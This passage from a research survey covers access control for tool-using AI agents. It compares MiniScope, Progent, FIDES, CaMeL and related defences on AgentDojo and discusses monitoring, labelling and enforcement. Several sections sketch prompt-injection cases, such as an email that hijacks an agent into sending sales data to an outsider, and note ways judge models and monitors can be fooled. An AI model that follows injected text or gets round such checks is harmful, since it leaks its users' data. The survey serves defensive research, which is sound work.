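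*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct rules and that people easily make mistakes when writing them. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the update step to loosen the rules. The solver addresses the second problem if whoever approves expansions refuses the bad ones.

### Permissions worked out from a plan

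MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) makes the agent submit a plan, then calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers it. The permissions are the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already define. This calculation is necessary because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for instance, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the permission hierarchy.

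MiniScope gives each scope v a cost, which is the number of operations it allows, and sets xᵥ to 1 if the agent receives the scope and 0 if it doesn't. It then solves:

minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ, so that at least one chosen scope covers each planned call

Suppose a plan requires reading a calendar's name and events. One scope covers the name and allows 2 operations, another covers the events and allows 4, and a third covers both but allows 12. MiniScope chooses the two narrow scopes because their counts add up to 6, which is less than 12.

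MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't yet have. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, an agent with permission to read mail opens a message that tells it to delete the message after replying. The agent's revised plan needs full access to the mailbox, so MiniScope asks for approval, which alerts the user. But MiniScope wouldn't stop the 10:42 theft if the agent already had permission to send mail, because a message to the auditor uses the same scope as a message to the manager.

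Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope in December 2025 on artificial requests to ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They measured permissions, delay and the burden on users, but not whether attacks succeeded or tasks were completed. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. Tasks involving several applications took about 5.2 seconds instead of 4.9. Asking a language model to choose the permissions took 20.5 seconds and produced broader permissions. GPT-5's choices allowed 3% to 12% more operations than necessary on average, and some open models' choices allowed about twice as many. In three months of simulated Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

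The same calculation revealed excessive permissions in commercial products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting mail, although the connector was advertised as only reading it.

Which scope is smallest depends on how one measures size. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. Counting operations also gives them equal weight, however dangerous they are, so a scope with two operations, one of which deletes files, counts as smaller than a scope with five that only read.

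A minimal set of permissions for a bad plan can still be too large. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report. One processes approved records on the company's own machine, while the other collects a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may require all of its permissions, but the task can be done without the extra ones. They therefore want the agent to look first for an adequate plan that fits within the permissions it already has, and to ask for more only if it finds none.

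Unprompted, agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that can do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

### Tracking where data came from and where it may go

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the FIDES system, which uses an integrity label to record whether data is trusted and a confidentiality label to list who may read it.

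When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. Suppose the employee, the manager and the finance director may read the sales file, but only the employee and the manager may read a note about the missing region. A summary based on both may go only to people on both lists:

{employee, manager, finance director} ∩ {employee, manager} = {employee, manager}

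The auditor isn't on the list. FIDES can still allow an email to someone outside the list if the agent decided to send it before reading anything untrusted, for example because the employee asked for it directly. Any decision the agent makes after reading an outsider's email counts as untrusted too, so the exception no longer applies.

Without a workaround, reading one outside email would block most of the agent's remaining work. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planner receives a placeholder, while a second model, which has no tools, reads the text and extracts the information needed for the task. The planner can also read the hidden text directly, but it can then no longer take some actions.

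CaMeL, an earlier design from 2025, is stricter. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a CaMeL agent's plan can't depend on the results that tools return as it works. The reporting agent could still look up a figure and put it in the summary, but it couldn't choose its next step based on something it found in an email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL also checks where the data in each tool call came from, so it can block an outgoing email containing stolen data even if the agent has permission to send mail.

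In tests by Costa and colleagues on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent and none succeeded against FIDES. But FIDES reduced the share of tasks completed from 75% to 59% for office work, from 70% to 41% for travel, from 98.8% to 52.5% for banking and from 93.3% to 47.6% for Slack. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the travel figure rose to 68%. In many of the banking failures, the user wanted the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as paying a bill, but FIDES blocked this because the file was untrusted.

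The zero is also partly due to how Costa and colleagues labeled the data. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to label its data before it knows which parts attackers will use, so it will probably miss some.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) compared Progent and CaMeL on the same 629 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo. Ma and Schmid had to adapt both systems to the test, and their paper promotes a competing system of their own. Their results for an unprotected agent come from a separate comparison that used GPT-4o mini, so the differences in the second and third rows of the table are approximate.

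| Defence | Who tested it | Successful attacks, without and with it | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, 2026 version | Its developers | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, June 2026 test | Developers of a rival | 31.5% → 3.8% | 70.1% → 60.8% |
| CaMeL, June 2026 test | Developers of a rival | 31.5% → 0% | 70.1% → 29.9% |
| FIDES, 2025 | Its developers | 152 attacks → none | 70–99% → 41–59%, depending on the type of task |

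Kolluri and colleagues note that systems such as CaMeL and FIDES also use more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. A newer system, described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), completes about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL without a separate planner. It stopped every attack but one. The benchmark counted that attack as successful because the agent quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel, even though it booked the right hotel.

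### What a document may decide

Hiding untrusted text from the planner doesn't settle how much a small piece of it should be allowed to influence. Costa and colleagues let the second model pass the planner a yes-or-no answer, because one word is unlikely to carry a hidden instruction. Zhou and Zhang object that if the question is "Is this draft approved for external release?", a single "yes" could send confidential data out of the company. Restricting the answer to one word stops the source from adding its own instruction, but doesn't give it authority to approve anything.

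The principle is that context may inform a decision without granting authority. Suppose an employee asks an agent to send a summary to "our contact at the partner firm." The agent can use a trusted directory to identify the contact as Alice, because the employee has already allowed that choice. If a document then asks the agent to copy Bob, only someone with the authority to release the summary can approve that new disclosure.

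The employee can also grant such authority in advance, for example by telling the agent to carry out the tasks on the manager's list as long as they involve only scheduling. A system can enforce this rule only if it records where each instruction came from. An agent that condenses ten emails into one summary may lose that record and later treat an outsider's request as the manager's approval.

### Counting what an agent could still do

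An attack success rate covers only the attacks somebody tried. Suppose one reporting agent is allowed to email only the manager and another is allowed to email any of 500 people. If both resist all of AgentDojo's attacks, they get the same score, even though a successful new attack on the second agent could reach 499 more people.

Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to count the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as those that occur. In their notation, P is the policy somebody approved, M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that put it into practice, and E(M(P)) is everything those controls allow. After a translation α into the policy's own terms, the result should fall within what the policy permits, written ⟦P⟧:

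α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

If the policy permits the agent to email one summary to Alice but the credential lets it send any email, the system fails this test even if the agent never emails anyone else.

They also want benchmarks to withdraw permissions midway, make services time out and run several agents at once, since a normal run may never expose the failures these conditions cause. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that developers should report legitimate actions wrongly refused, the burden on users, delay, compatibility with existing identity systems, and whether audit records survive. The published results are incomplete by these standards. The studies of Progent and MiniScope, for example, measured largely different things.

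### When the judging model is misled

A model that judges an agent's actions can be fooled much as the agent can. Beyond Zero's models read documents to judge their sensitivity and read the agent's prompts and plans to infer its purpose. An outsider may have written some of that text, and a hijacked agent might describe the theft of the sales file as a routine audit.

The main reply is that fixed rules apply whatever the model concludes. A rule against sending sales files outside the company would block the email to the auditor even if the model approved it. If the model can only add restrictions, an attacker who fools it still faces the fixed rules, which limits the harm. Valente and Zalewski envisage a more flexible system, which could expand permissions as well as shrink them and drop some checks when the risk looks low.

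The fixed rules can also fail because some depend on information produced by a model. The rule that stopped SalesGenie applies only to documents with the highest sensitivity label. If a model gave the strategy document a lower label, the rule would not block the agent. A company can reduce this risk by having people label its most sensitive documents and letting models raise those labels but not lower them.

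### Guessing what the employee wants

Beyond Zero's reasoning draws on the user's apparent intent, but it can infer that someone would agree to an action when they haven't actually agreed. The employee's job, projects and past emails may all suggest that they would want an auditor to have the sales figures, even though they didn't ask for this. Work assignments have the same limitation because they show what the employee may need for the job, not what the employee has allowed an agent to do.

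It is safer to use a model's inference to stop an action than to allow one. If the model flags an action as not fitting the task, the system can refuse it or ask the employee. But the system should still ask about a new recipient, even if the model predicts that the employee would probably approve. Progent and the SalesGenie example both follow this pattern when the agent needs more access, although Progent's users can choose to approve every expansion automatically.

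Asking users to approve data can be less tiresome than asking them to approve each action. Kolluri and colleagues, who built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES, give the example of an email with ten tasks, for which FIDES would normally require ten approvals. Prudentia can instead ask the user once to endorse the email as trustworthy, then do all ten tasks. But the endorsement covers the whole email, including any hidden eleventh instruction the user overlooked.

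### Blocked work

*SPA* (2026), a study of another information-flow system, provides the best evidence that these checks can stop legitimate work. Without the checks, its main configuration completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks, and four attacks succeeded. With them, no attack succeeded in 949 runs, but the agent completed only 29% of tasks, a drop of almost half. The checks stopped about 53% of the agent's attempts, usually because a plan used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data.

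Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agent, because its task counts as failed if it needs even one human approval, while the unprotected agent may do anything without asking. Companies that use unprotected agents often make people approve every important action, so a fairer measure is how many approvals each agent needs. On AgentDojo, FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia, partly because Prudentia told the planner which rules applied so that it could avoid breaking them.

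Other researchers try to help agents finish a task after a refusal. *APPA* (2026) describes an agent that receives suggested remedies and can continue risky work in an isolated branch. On a benchmark of long office tasks, removing the remedies cut its completion rate to 35%, and removing the branches cut it to 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either case, so the agent's safety did not depend on these recovery steps.

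Some refusals happen because labels spread too far, which researchers call label creep. If a model reads ten documents and uses one, a cautious system labels the answer as if it came from all ten. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a result, and it removed half of this excess labelling in a test with a small model, Qwen3-8B. But it missed an influence in 3.9% of episodes, so it loses some of the certainty that fixed labels provide.

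In Beyond Zero, a false alarm can restrict the employee as well as block the agent's action. Valente and Zalewski expect the system to make the vast majority of containment decisions itself. In the SalesGenie example, the agent tries to open the document and the system contains the salesperson. An outsider might exploit this by planting text that makes an employee's agent try to open forbidden files, which could lock the employee out. Restricting the agent first would reduce that danger, and separate agent identities make this possible.

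### Watching the staff

To judge whether an action is normal, Beyond Zero needs detailed information about the people involved. Possible sources include personnel records, browser activity, the files and programs on employees' computers, and their instructions to agents. The system stores a large amount of this data long term and compares employees with their peers.

Valente and Zalewski give the example of a system administrator who starts looking up basic questions that any experienced colleague could answer. The system treats the searches as a possible sign that someone has taken over the account, and later requires a security-key touch before a risky operation. The response is mild and the threat is plausible, but an employee who has just changed teams or returned from a long illness might make the same searches. Staff who know that the company scores their questions may also stop looking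 things up.

A company can get much of the protection without this surveillance. Neither Progent's rule that the report may go only to the manager nor FIDES's list of permitted readers requires knowledge of the employee's habits. Recording an agent's actions is also less intrusive than recording a person's, although the employee's instructions to the agent can still reveal private matters. The strongest reason to profile people is to detect the theft of an employee's account, which is a different problem from controlling an agent.

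### Finding a place to enforce the decision

A company can decide on each action separately only if a system can intercept the action before it takes effect. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common software for building agents and found that the software controlled which tools an agent had but by default did not authorize each call. An agent with a mail tool could therefore send anything to anyone unless the developer added a check.

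Developers can fairly easily add a check on each action to an agent they run themselves. Progent can work as a proxy between the agent and its tools, which requires no change to the agent's code. The proxy can't control built-in tools that bypass it, but a version inside the agent's own software can. MiniScope goes further by keeping the user's credentials away from the agent, so the agent can't reach the service by another route.

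The decision also has to apply to the exact action that follows. In Ma and Schmid's system, only a separate program, the executor, can send mail. The agent submits a proposed email, and a policy engine approves a code computed from the email's recipient, contents and other details. The executor recomputes the code before sending. If the agent has changed the manager's address to the auditor's since the approval, the codes differ and the executor refuses to send the email.

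Even an exact check covers only what the company knows about the tool. A charting tool might start forwarding data to another firm without changing its name or arguments, and the check would keep approving it. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with a description of what data it may send, who may receive it and what changes the tool may make. The company would review this description whenever the tool's behaviour changed.

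Online services that companies rent are the hardest case. Valente and Zalewski want every such service to let a customer's own system make access decisions, but they say the industry still has to standardise this. Without it, a company can put a gateway in front of the service for its own agents. The gateway doesn't help with agents that the vendor runs inside the service, because their requests never leave the vendor's systems.
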